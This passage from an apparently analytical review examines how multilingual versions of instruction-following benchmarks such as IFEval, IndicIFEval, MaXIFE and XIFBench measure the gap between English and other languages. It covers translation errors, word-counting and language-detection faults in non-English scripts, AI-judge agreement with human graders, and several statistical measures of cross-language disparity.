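Dussolle and colleagues wrote new prompts in French, Spanish and Japanese, with a native speaker in charge of each language. They kept most of IFEval's constraints, removed those on word counts and capital letters for Japanese, and added 22 that make sense in only one language. For example, a Spanish prompt might set how often the letter ñ appears, and a Japanese one might forbid katakana, the script used mainly for foreign words.

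Models did poorly on two language-specific rules that a translation of IFEval would not test. Eight models, including o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, avoided katakana when told to only 14% of the time on average, and never followed the rule about the letter ñ.

The new constraints also make the Japanese scores hard to compare with the English ones. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.7% in English and 75.7% in Japanese, an 11-point gap. On the constraints that Japanese shares with English, it scored 84.8% in Japanese, which shrinks the gap to about 2 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 7. The failures on katakana matter to Japanese users, but English has no equivalent constraint.

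Dussolle and colleagues contrast the ñ result with good English scores on similar tasks, such as using the letter c at least 60 times. The comparison isn't fair, because the Spanish rule requires an exact number of a rare letter, while the English one sets a minimum for a common letter. The Spanish set is also small, with only four prompts each for the ñ rule and most other constraints. It has 137 constraints in total, so o1's 6-point lead in Spanish over English amounts to about eight constraints. The Spanish prompts also aren't translations of the English ones.

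#### Adapting the translation

For Marco-Bench-MIF, Zeng and colleagues began with Google Translate and had professional translators correct the result. Language models then replaced foreign names and topics with familiar ones. Three models voted on each change, and a person reviewed any that most of them rejected. The team took special care with elements that translations often get wrong, including keywords, closing phrases, postscripts and counts of Latin letters. A model also sorted failed answers by whether the answer, the prompt or the checking program was at fault, and reviewers inspected the suspicious cases.

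This is the most thorough repair of an IFEval translation so far, and it covers 29 languages besides English. But only Arabic, Spanish, Malay, Yoruba and Chinese received the full repair. In the other 24, the cultural adaptation covered all of the simplest prompts, which have a single formatting rule and make up a fifth of the English set, but only a selection of the rest.

Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. One Malay prompt asks for a five-day itinerary with exactly three bullet points, but the answers the paper shows from Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Flash are both four-line poems about islands. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models have learned Malay literary patterns too well. It seems more likely that the answers belong to a different prompt, since two companies' models are very unlikely to make the same strange mistake independently.

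Even good adaptation can make a task easier or harder by changing its topic. A model may have learned more about Thanksgiving than about Diwali, or a banned word may be easier to avoid in one story than in another. *IndicIFEval* reduces this problem by changing the English text before translating it, so all 14 Indic languages get the same task. For example, it replaces the president of the United States with the prime minister of India.

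#### Translating the keywords first

*IndicIFEval* deals with mismatched keywords by reversing the usual order and translating each keyword first, on its own. The researchers put the translated keyword into the English sentence and then translated the mixed sentence. A program confirmed that the result still contained the keyword, so the prompt and the checker should always use the same one. If a prompt about German requires a German word, that word stays in German.

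A native speaker then checked the translation into each language. Of the original 541 prompts, 490 were worth translating, and 321 were correct in all 14 languages. The comparison with English uses only those 321, so it is well matched but leaves out two-fifths of IFEval. The remaining prompts are also the ones that translate easily, and they may not be typical.

The corrections show how translation quality varies between languages, which is rarely measured. Reviewers changed 9 of the 200 keywords in Hindi, 38 in Assamese, 58 in Nepali and 61 in Sanskrit. They also rejected 3 of the 490 Hindi prompts and 50 of the Assamese ones. Without these checks, the Sanskrit test would have had many more keyword errors than the Hindi one. Languages with fewer resources didn't always need more corrections, since Malayalam needed only 5 keyword changes and had no prompts rejected. Each language had only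 one reviewer, so some of the variation may come from how strict that person was.

#### Starting from native text

The second half of *IndicIFEval* avoids translation. The researchers searched a large collection of Indic text for passages that already met a constraint, such as using a certain word twice or having five sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a prompt that could have led to each passage. Every constraint can therefore be met in the language, and the keywords are words people really use. The method covers six kinds of constraint that had caused trouble in translation, including keywords, first words and the number of sentences.

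These prompts have no English version, so they can't show whether the gap to English changed. *IndicIFEval* also warns against comparing the Indic languages with one another, because each language has its own prompts.

Subject to that warning, the differences between languages look smaller on the native prompts. The 19 models that took both halves scored 18 points lower in Sanskrit than in Hindi on the translated prompts, but only 7 points lower on the native ones. However, the scores of individual models suggest that translation did not cause most of the 18-point gap.

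| Model | Translated prompts | Prompts from native text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.1 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.3 | 52.7 |

Averaged over the 14 Indic languages, Llama 3.1 8B beats the far stronger Gemini 3 Pro on the native prompts, and Llama 3.2 1B is only 10 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Weak models may be meeting some of these constraints by accident, while strong models may lose points by writing longer answers that miss an exact count. Whatever the reason, a test that barely separates Gemini 3 Pro from a model with a billion parameters can't be expected to detect a difference between how well models follow instructions in Hindi and in Sanskrit.

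### Machine-translated and localised prompts compared

Only Zeng and colleagues appear to have tested the same models on both a machine-translated and a localised version of IFEval. They tested 25 models in five languages. According to their abstract, machine translation understates accuracy by 7 to 22%. Their tables don't support that range, though *IndicIFEval* repeats it.

The next table shows the averages over all 25 models. The prompt-level and instruction-level scores are each the mean of the strict and loose versions.

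| Language | Prompt-level, machine-translated | Prompt-level, localised | Prompt-level change | Instruction-level change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 48.77 | 51.29 | +2.52 | +1.85 |
| Chinese | 53.60 | 55.24 | +1.64 | +1.48 |
| Malay | 57.36 | 56.31 | −1.05 | −0.99 |
| Spanish | 64.58 | 63.27 | −1.31 | +7.76 |
| Yoruba | 19.77 | 22.13 | +2.36 | +2.08 |

Nine of the ten changes are smaller than 3 points, and three of them are negative. The claim doesn't hold as a relative change either, because the Yoruba prompt-level average is then about 11% too low and the Arabic one 5% too low. No single model gains 22 points. The largest gain is 17 points, for Ministral 8B in Spanish at instruction level. The ends of the published range resemble two numbers in the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 7.1 points in Yoruba and the localised Yoruba average of 22.1%. If the range came from these numbers,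 it is a mistake, because the second is a score and not a difference.

The one large average, 8 points for Spanish, is hard to believe. All 25 models met a larger share of constraints in the localised version, yet 16 of them fully satisfied fewer prompts. This could happen if the localised prompts contained extra constraints that almost any answer meets, such as a request to reply in Spanish. Those would raise the instruction-level score without changing the prompt-level score. If so, the 8 points are weak evidence about the quality of the translation.

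Localisation narrows the gap between languages only if it helps the low-resource language more than the others. At prompt level, Yoruba trails the average of the other four languages by 36.3 points with machine-translated prompts and by 34.4 with localised ones, so poor translation accounts for about 2 points, or a twentieth of the gap.

That average hides large and contradictory changes in individual models.

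| Model | Yoruba, machine-translated | Yoruba, localised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.35 | 55.45 | +7.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.40 | 53.30 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 56.85 | 51.75 | −5.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.45 | 44.85 | −3.60 |
| Qwen-Max | 21.25 | 31.65 | +10.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.80 | 29.95 | +9.15 |

Zeng and colleagues highlight Claude's gain but don't discuss GPT-4o's loss. In Yoruba, GPT-4o leads Claude by 8.5 points with machine-translated prompts but trails it by 3.7 with localised ones. It isn't obvious why better prompts would raise Claude's score and lower GPT-4o's. Only the table's top four models, out of 25, satisfied more than 40% of Yoruba prompts, and on average those four gained nothing from localisation. So the choice of prompts hardly affects how far Yoruba trails overall, but it can change which model looks best in Yoruba.

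The comparison has other weaknesses. Localisation changed the topics as well as the wording, so the effect of better translation can't be separated from that of new content. The results for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are almost identical in Malay and Yoruba but differ by about 8 points in Spanish, so the table may include the same answers twice. Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language of the five. Google Translate may do worse in Quechua or Zulu, where a bad translation could lower scores by more than 2 points.

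### The weakest tests go to the smallest languages

A study that covers many languages often has to use whatever tests exist. *European-IFEval*, a 50-language collection by Sant and colleagues, uses tests prepared by native speakers or professional translators where they are available. For other languages, it uses Marco-Bench-MIF or, if that doesn't cover the language, MultiIFEval, in which a language model translated and adapted the English prompts with the help of Wikipedia text.

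Sorting their list of sources by their own resource levels shows the problem.

| Resource level | Prepared by people | Marco-Bench-MIF | Translated by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (21 languages) | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Medium (15 languages) | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Low (14 languages) | 0 | 0 | 14 |

A language model translated the test for every low-resource language, including Faroese and Sicilian, but for only 4 of the 21 high-resource languages. If models score lower in Sicilian than in Italian, the cause could be the models' poor Sicilian or poor Sicilian in the test, and the average scores for each resource level don't separate the two. The model that translated the prompts was presumably also trained on little Sicilian, so the test and the answers are probably worse for the same reason.

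The weaker tests could also make the gap look too small. Broken constraints can be easier to meet, and a language model may do better on text written by another model than on a human translation.

The medium group allows a partial check because people prepared the tests for Basque, Estonian and Galician but not for the other 12 languages. The high group allows a similar comparison of Bulgarian, Lithuanian, Norwegian Bokmål and Slovak with the rest. If the type of test made no difference, languages with machine-made tests should do about as well as others with similar amounts of text. The low group allows no such comparison. Professionally translating the prompts into two or three of its languages, such as Faroese and Luxembourgish, would reveal more about the low-resource gap than adding ten more languages with machine-made tests.

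This confound matters less for Sant and colleagues' own purpose, which was to compare differently trained versions of a model in the same language. They gave every version the same test, so the test's faults affect all of them.

### Familiar English constraints

The gap also depends on the English score, which may be too high. IFEval has been public since 2023, and its 25 kinds of constraint are easy to train on. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models have overfitted to these constraints, meaning that they have learned to follow them better than constraints in general. At least one developer has said publicly that it built training data from IFEval's list.

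To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a set of 300 English prompts. They wrote 58 new constraints and attached them to real user requests that they had kept out of public datasets. Many models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

The size of that drop exaggerates the overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. One requires two statements for every question, which is much harder than avoiding commas. A training experiment in the same paper gives cleaner evidence of overfitting. A model trained on IFEval's constraints with numbers outside the test's range did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained with the test's own range. Some of what a model learns from such training is evidently tied to the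 details of the test.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested only English, so the effect on the gap is an inference. If developers train models on IFEval's constraints mainly in English, English scores will rise more than scores in other languages, and every translated version of IFEval will show a wider gap than a test with unfamiliar constraints would. The gap could grow from one model to the next even if the newer model is no worse in Yoruba.

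GPT-4o's Romanian scores fit the explanation that practice on IFEval's constraints has inflated English scores. They are lower than its English scores on Marco-Bench-MIF, which is built on IFEval, but not on MaXIFE, which has its own prompts. A quirk of MaXIFE could also explain this difference. Translating IFBench into a few languages would help test the explanation. If it is right, English's lead should be smaller on IFBench's new constraints than on IFEval's.

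Even then, most of the gap in Yoruba would remain. A rough check is to use Spanish as the baseline, since models have probably had less practice with IFEval in Spanish. On Marco-Bench-MIF, this shrinks the average gap only from 47 points to 43, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 28 to 25.

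## Do automatic checkers and AI judges score every language equally well?

No, checking programs written for English miscount words and sentences in many other languages, and AI judges can misread answers in languages they know poorly. These errors are separate from the faulty prompts described above and can occur even when a prompt is translated perfectly. They lower some scores in low-resource languages and raise others. In MaXIFE, where a direct estimate is possible, the AI judge widened the gap between English and Zulu by about 2 points on the constraints it graded.

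### How a program counts words and sentences

IFEval's original programs use NLTK, a standard text-processing toolkit. They count words as unbroken runs of letters and digits. They count sentences with a splitter trained on English, which looks for full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.

Both methods fail on Hindi. Its sentences end with a vertical line (।), which the English splitter ignores. Most of its vowels are written as signs attached to a consonant, and computers class these signs as marks, not letters, so a run of letters can stop in the middle of a word.

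Suppose a Hindi prompt asks for a description of a home in at least three sentences and fewer than 15 words, and a model replies:

मेरा घर छोटा है। घर के पास नदी है। मुझे नदी पसंद है।

(My house is small. There is a river near the house. I like the river.)

| Constraint | True count | Count by the English tools | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three sentences | 3 | 1 | Failed |
| Fewer than 15 words | 13 | 18 | Failed |

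The first word, मेरा ("my"), counts as two words because a vowel sign separates its consonants. The reply is correct but scores zero, even under loose scoring.

The same faults can also let a wrong answer pass. Under a limit of "fewer than four sentences", a Hindi essay of any length passes if it has almost no question or exclamation marks. When the prompt asks for at least 300 words, a reply of about 220 would pass if the checker overcounts at the same rate as in this example.

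Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program treats everything between two punctuation marks as one word. It counts 我喜欢喝茶 ("I like drinking tea") as one word, although the sentence has four words and five characters. Thai has no spaces between words either, and it usually separates sentences with a space instead of a punctuation mark, so the English sentence splitter counts a whole paragraph as one sentence.

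Word counts can be wrong even in languages written in Latin script. Yoruba marks tone with accents, and some combinations of a dotted letter and an accent have no single character. Computers store those accents separately, so the program counts ọ̀rẹ́ ("friend") as two words. A keyword search can also fail when a model leaves out the tone marks, as many people do online. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in Yoruba tests.

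### Digits, commas and word endings

Bengali has its own numerals, so an automatic checker that looks only for the digits 0 to 9 will miss a list numbered ১, ২ and ৩ and fail a correct answer.

Punctuation often causes the opposite error, in which a checker passes text that breaks the instruction. Chinese and Japanese use full-width marks, which are as wide as a whole character and have different computer codes from English marks. If an instruction bans commas, a program that searches only for the English comma will pass a Chinese text full of them. Arabic also has its own comma.

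In many languages, a word also changes form depending on its role in the sentence. The Turkish word for "book" is *kitap*, but it becomes *kitabı* in "I read the book". A checker that searches for *kitap* misses this form, so it can fail a response that includes the word as required or pass one that uses the word when the prompt forbids it.

Liu and colleagues allow for all three problems in MaXIFE. Their programs recognise Bengali numerals and full-width punctuation, and they have separate keyword-matching rules for languages with plural endings, repeated words or other suffixes. None of these rules covers prefixes, which mark the plural in Zulu (*umuntu*, person; *abantu*, people). Accepting other forms of a word also requires interpreting the prompt, since a user who puts a word in quotation marks may want exactly that form.

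A checker can also fail a correct answer in any language if it still searches for the English keyword when the prompt asks for, say, a French one. CL-IFEval may have this fault in every translated language, not only Yoruba, which could explain its large French and Spanish gaps. The word and sentence counters are a less likely cause because they work fairly well for both languages.

### What adapted checkers still get wrong

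*IndicIFEval* replaces NLTK with the Indic NLP Library, which splits words and sentences by the conventions of Indic scripts. This addresses the most obvious problems in Hindi and related languages.

MaXIFE counts words in three ways. It splits text at spaces for languages such as English and Malay, counts characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and has a separate method for scripts such as those of Tamil, Telugu and Hindi. Counting characters suits Chinese, because people normally measure the length of Chinese text in characters. But Korean puts spaces between words, so the count is right only if the Korean prompts ask for characters.

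Such choices matter because MaXIFE's partial credit falls quickly when a reply misses a length limit:

score = 1 − 20 × R², with a minimum of 0

R is the distance from the nearest limit, divided by that limit. Suppose the prompt asks for 60 to 80 words. A reply gets full marks if the program counts 60 words, but if another counting method gives only 48, R is 12/60 = 0.2 and the score drops to 0.2.

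This casts some doubt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 12.1% for keeping Tamil replies within a word range. Its replies may have been too short, or the separate method for counting Tamil words may undercount them. A counting error is less likely to explain the similar score in Quechua (13.7%), where the program presumably just counts the words between spaces.

### Recognising the language of an answer

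When a prompt specifies the language of the reply, IFEval's original program checks that language with langdetect, which recognises 55 languages. Yoruba, Zulu and Quechua are not among them, so langdetect can't confirm that a reply is in one of these languages. For European-IFEval, Sant and colleagues use GlotLID, which covers more than 1,600 languages and varieties, because it handles low-resource languages better.

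Ajayi, Umwari and colleagues (2025), in *Language Diversity*, tested GlotLID on news articles in three African languages. It correctly identified all 62 Yoruba articles and 98.8% of the 86 Amharic ones, but only 91.4% of the 105 in Kinyarwanda. It may have mistaken some of these for Kirundi, the closely related language of neighbouring Burundi. With so few articles, the true error rate for Kinyarwanda could be from about 5% to 15%. AfroLID, a tool built for African languages, identified 97.1% of the Kinyarwanda articles correctly. Llama 3.3 70B made no mistakes, but it only had to choose among four languages.

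If a test checked the language of every reply and wrongly rejected 9% of those in Kinyarwanda, a model that correctly followed half the prompts would score about 46% instead of 50%. The loss is much smaller on IFEval-style tests that check the language in only some prompts.

The language of a model's reply can be harder to identify than that of a news article, because the reply may contain code, headings or English technical terms. Ajayi and colleagues also tested the tools on Reddit posts, and GlotLID labelled only 21.6% of those in a Yoruba forum as Yoruba. Most of the posts were largely English, so the low share doesn't measure GlotLID's errors. But mixed text does complicate the task. AfroLID has no label for English, and it classified some of the mixed posts as Swahili or Wolof.

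Language identification errors will usually widen the gap, because the tools seldom fail to recognise English.

### Why a weak judge can be too harsh or too generous

An AI judge that reads Zulu poorly may miss the irony in a sarcastic reply and fail it. It may also pass a reply that has the right headings and a few words on the topic but makes no sense. When the judge doesn't understand an answer, its verdict depends on whether it tends to pass or fail doubtful cases.

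Early evidence suggested that AI judges were too generous. In 2024, Hada and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with about 20,000 human judgements in eight languages and found that GPT-4 tended to score higher than people did. They recommended checking its scores against native speakers' scores, especially for low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. In related work that year, they found that AI judges did better across languages when asked about one criterion at a time. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) adopted this method.

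Many researchers still don't make such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language processing that mention AI judges, but only 33 of those papers use them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 rely on a single judge. According to the survey, judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

### How often judges agree with people

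Liu and colleagues report the opposite for MaXIFE, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded constraints such as tone and style. They conclude that the judge works about equally well in high-, medium- and low-resource languages, but they tested only one language from each group. The "consistency rates" between Claude and people were 97.3% for English (high-resource), 95.2% for Malay (medium) and 94.6% for Zulu (low).

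Nearly all of these rates equal the lower average score divided by the higher one. In English, for example, the judge's average was 87.8% and the human average was 90.2%, and 87.8 / 90.2 = 97.3%. The rates don't measure how often the judge and people agreed on an answer. If people passed five of ten answers and the judge passed only the other five, this method would give 100% consistency, although they disagreed on every answer.

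On average, the judge's scores were 2.4 points lower than people's in English, 4.0 lower in Malay and 4.5 lower in Zulu. This made the gap between English and Zulu look larger, though not for every model.

| Model | English–Zulu gap, human scores | English–Zulu gap, judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.0 | 11.9 |
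| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Average | 18.5 | 20.6 |

The judge's scores doubled Claude's own gap between languages. The judge scored Claude's English answers at 99.1%, while people scored them at 94.7%. That looks like favouritism, but the judge scored Claude's Zulu answers 3.5 points lower than people did. The sample was only 100 instructions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The effect on MaXIFE as a whole is small because the judge grades only 15 of the 47 kinds of constraint. If all kinds were equally common, a gap 2 points wider on the judged constraints would widen the overall gap by less than 1 point.

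Li and colleagues measured how often people agreed with XIFBench's judge, GPT-4o. The judge receives the original English prompt along with the English yes/no questions, so the reply is the only text it has to process in another language. Two people checked its verdicts on 360 replies. Agreement was 95.8% in English, 96.8% in Chinese, 95.4% in Hindi and 92.3% in Swahili. When GPT-4o instead gave each reply a single score from 1 to 10, agreement was between 55% and 70%.

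Swahili tied with English for the highest agreement under the single-mark method. Li and colleagues explain that two of the three models wrote such poor Swahili that the judge could easily detect their failures.

The same problem affects the yes/no results. The three models met about 90% of all requirements in English, so a judge that always said yes would agree with people about 90% of the time. In Swahili they met about 52%, and the same lazy judge would be right only about half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

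kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the sampled replies resemble the full test, and the judge and people said yes equally often, chance agreement is about 82% in English and 50% in Swahili. Kappa is then roughly 0.76 in English and 0.85 in Swahili, even though raw agreement is higher in English. The lower raw agreement in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o judges Swahili worse. The higher kappa doesn't prove that it judges Swahili better, because many of the Swahili failures were obvious.

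### The same content in different languages

Researchers can also test a judge without human graders by giving it the same material in several languages. If its verdicts differ, at least one is wrong.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found that verdicts often changed with the language. GPT-4o was the most consistent model tested, but its best kappa across languages was only 0.54 for yes/no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. Fu and Liu also tested Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, and concluded that extra multilingual training may not make a model a better judge.

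*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports similar inconsistency, with kappa between 0.20 and 0.55 on six datasets. It also shows that a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. The judge was most consistent on difficult knowledge questions, where it was right 56% of the time. On a story-completion test it was right 74% of the time, but its kappa was 0.24.

These results look much worse than XIFBench's, but the tasks are different. A judge needs knowledge and reasoning to decide whether an answer to a difficult question is correct, but checking whether each section has two sentences mostly requires reading. Specific English questions probably make a judge more reliable, though testing this directly would require using the same checklist on the same replies in several languages.

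### What native speakers found in other kinds of test

Government AI safety institutes and partner bodies ran the largest joint comparison of this kind, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether two models refused harmful requests in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. Another model judged every reply, and human annotators reviewed its verdicts. The researchers concluded that the judge was promising as a baseline but still needed human oversight, especially for ambiguous replies. In several languages, for instance, models gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions.

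The human verdicts had flaws too. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In a follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants used two AI judges instead of one.

In another safety test, *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 replies. Kappa averaged 0.63 across languages. It rose slightly when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement, so some disagreements were over borderline cases.

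Newer AI judges can be too harsh. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores for tutoring answers with those given by native speakers of ten African languages. The native speakers gave higher scores on most criteria, especially teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. The difference was smaller for naturalness and coherence, and Yoruba and Zulu were among the languages with more disagreement. However, the answers were lessons in English about African languages, so the scoring mainly tested GPT-5.2's knowledge of facts about those languages, not its ability to read long texts in them. The native speakers may also have been lenient.

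### Which way the errors push the gap

Errors that are equally common in every language make the gap look smaller. Suppose a scorer fails 5% of correct answers and passes 5% of wrong ones, and a model truly satisfies 90% of English prompts and 50% of Yoruba ones. The measured scores are:

- English: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%
- Yoruba: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 50%

The measured gap is 36 points instead of 40 because Yoruba has more wrong answers that can pass by mistake. For the gap to look too large, the scorer would have to be stricter in Yoruba, failing more than 13% of correct Yoruba answers in this example.

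Language identification and exact keyword searches are likely to be harsher, while English-only comma searches and sentence limits are more lenient. Programs that still use IFEval's English tools probably widen the gap overall, at least for prompts that require keywords or a particular language, but nobody seems to have measured the net effect. It isn't clear whether AI judges are generally harsher or more lenient than people. The judges in MaXIFE and AfriLangTutor were harsher, but GPT-4 in 2024 was more generous.

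On Marco-Bench-MIF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored Mistral Large by nearly 45 points in Yoruba. The same programs checked both models, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain most of that gap.

Small gaps are much less reliable than large ones. In MaXIFE, the strongest models' scores in medium-resource and high-resource languages differ by only 2 to 5 points, and errors in counting, keyword matching and judging could together create or hide a difference of that size.

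## How should the size of the gap be stated?

The safest way to state a gap is to give both scores, the difference between them in percentage points and the number of prompts, because any single summary number can mislead. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scores 9 points lower on average in Indic languages than in English, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 43 points lower. But both models fail about 3.4 times as often in the Indic languages as in English, so their gaps are about equal by that measure.

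### Four measures of the same gap

Call a model's English score E and its score in another language L, both in percent. The common measures are:

- point difference = E − L
- ratio of scores = L / E
- ratio of failure rates = (100 − L) / (100 − E)
- best minus worst = highest score − lowest score, over all the languages tested

The next table applies them to four models from *IndicIFEval*, which gave every model the same 321 prompts in English and 14 Indic languages. L is the average over the Indic languages.

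| Model | English | Indic average | Point difference | Ratio of scores | Ratio of failure rates | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 87.5 | 8.8 | 0.91 | 3.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.0 | 73.6 | 12.4 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 43.4 | 0.47 | 3.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 40.8 |

The point difference is the number of extra failures per 100 prompts. Someone who has to correct or discard failed answers will usually care most about this number, which is much larger for Llama 3.1 8B than for Gemini 3 Flash.

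The ratio of failure rates compares how reliable the model is for two groups of users. Gemini 3 Flash fails one prompt in 27 in English and one in 8 in the Indic languages, which the ratio shows more clearly than a difference of 9 points. But the ratio can also make a weak model look better than it is. Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest ratio in the table because it fails 46% of the English prompts, so its failure rate can't rise much in relative terms. Its point difference is also smaller than that of Llama 3.1 8B, although it scores lower in all 15 languages.

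When the English score is high, a few more or fewer English failures can change the ratio of failure rates a lot. Gemini 3 Flash failed only 12 of the 321 English prompts. With two fewer failures its ratio would be 4.0, and with two more it would be 2.9. A faulty checker can also distort the ratio. If one caused 2 percentage points of the failures in every language, the corrected failure rates would be 1.7% and 10.5%. The ratio would then be about 6, while the difference would still be 8.8 percentage points.

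Statisticians often prefer the odds ratio, which gives the same answer whether one counts successes or failures. Gemini 3 Flash has 26 successes for each failure in English and 7 in the Indic languages, an odds ratio of 3.7. The odds ratio for Llama 3.1 8B is 7.2. This measure is useful in statistical models, but few readers find it intuitive, so it works better as a supplement to the two scores than as the main figure.

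### Measures of spread across many languages

Ojewale and colleagues measure the gap as the best language's score minus the worst language's score. This is easy to understand, but the gap can only stay the same or grow as a study adds languages, so gaps from studies with different sets of languages aren't comparable.

The range between the highest and lowest scores also includes chance differences, because it always uses the extremes. Suppose a model's true score were 87.5% in all 14 Indic languages. If each language had its own random set of 321 prompts, chance alone would produce a range of about 6 points. Using the same prompts in every language should reduce this. Gemini 3 Flash has a range of 10.6 points among the Indic languages, but without Sanskrit the range is 5.3, which could be mostly noise.

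*DEPART* (2026), a study of disparities between languages in tests of language understanding and reasoning, also considers two measures that use every language's score. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference between the scores of two languages picked at random, divided by twice the mean score. Both are 0 when all the scores are equal.

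Halving every score changes neither measure. A model that scores 90% and 60% in two languages gets the same values as one that scores 45% and 30%, although its point difference is twice as large. *DEPART* warns that low values can hide large gaps. Even for the model with the lowest Gini coefficient, the difference between its best and worst languages averaged about a third of its mean score.

In MaXIFE, GPT-4o scores 50 points lower in Quechua than in Swedish, but its Gini coefficient over the 23 languages is only 0.05, where 0 would mean perfect equality. The coefficient is based on the average difference over all pairs of languages, so one very low score has little effect on it. Such measures also don't reflect which languages do badly, so a model that failed in English and excelled in Quechua could get the same value.

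Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, try to separate real disparities from the effects of the chosen languages, models and experimental set-up. They propose three measures, called the performance realisation ratio, its coefficient of variation, and language potential. In a case study of 13 model variants on 11 datasets, they found that a model with higher overall scores isn't necessarily fairer across languages.

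A cruder way to allow for a faulty or unusually hard test is to divide a model's score by the best score any model gets in that language. If the Sanskrit prompts are flawed, the best model's score should fall too. But the division also removes weaknesses that all models share. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest Sanskrit score in *IndicIFEval*, so by this measure it gets 100% in Sanskrit and 99% in English, even though it fails 14% of the Sanskrit prompts and 5% of the English ones. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how often Sanskrit users will get a wrong answer.

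### How small losses per constraint add up

The size of the gap also depends on whether the score counts individual requirements or whole prompts. XIFBench, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, reports both. GPT-4o met 93.6% of requirements in English and 90.8% in Swahili, a gap of 2.8 points. But it met every requirement in 76.9% of English prompts and 65.6% of Swahili prompts, a gap of 11.3 points. An earlier version of GPT-4o judged the responses.

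The larger gap follows mostly from arithmetic. If a model meets each requirement with probability p, and a failure on one requirement doesn't affect the others, it meets all k requirements with probability p × p × … × p, or p^k. XIFBench's instructions have 4.66 requirements on average. (The paper's total of 1,664 requirements would imply only 3 per instruction, but for most instructions that total seems to count only the constraints that the researchers added.) The prediction for GPT-4o is therefore:

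- English: 0.936^4.66 = 73.5%
- Swahili: 0.908^4.66 = 63.8%

The predicted gap is 9.7 points, close to the actual 11.3. When the difference in p is small, the gap is about k × p^(k−1) times that difference, which is 3.5 times here.

The table shows how well the same formula works for other models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Requirements met, English | Requirements met, Swahili | Whole prompts, English | Whole prompts, Swahili | Predicted, English | Predicted, Swahili |
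|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.6 | 90.8 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.3 | 89.5 | 78.1 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1 | 74.5 | 66.1 | 40.1 | 58.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7 | 73.4 | 70.9 | 34.8 | 66.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.5 | 40.9 | 67.7 | 10.4 | 62.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8 | 10.0 | 59.9 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |

Every prediction is too low, and the largest errors are in Swahili. This is most likely because failures cluster. When a model misinterprets the request or lapses into poor Swahili, its answer fails many requirements at once, which leaves more answers with no failures. Some prompts are also much easier than others.

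*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested the assumption of independence directly, though not across languages. The study gave 15 models 1 to 12 constraints at a time, drawn from 36 kinds that a program can check. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.07.

Even so, applying p^k to an average can give a result that is far off. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of single constraints on average and all eight in 5.7% of prompts, whereas the formula gives less than 0.1%. Pooling strong and weak models probably explains much of the difference. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another 2%, their average is 41%, but the stronger one satisfies all eight in about 17% of prompts. The formula therefore works best for one model with a high score, such as GPT-4o in XIFBench,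 and poorly for an average over many models or over prompts of very different difficulty.

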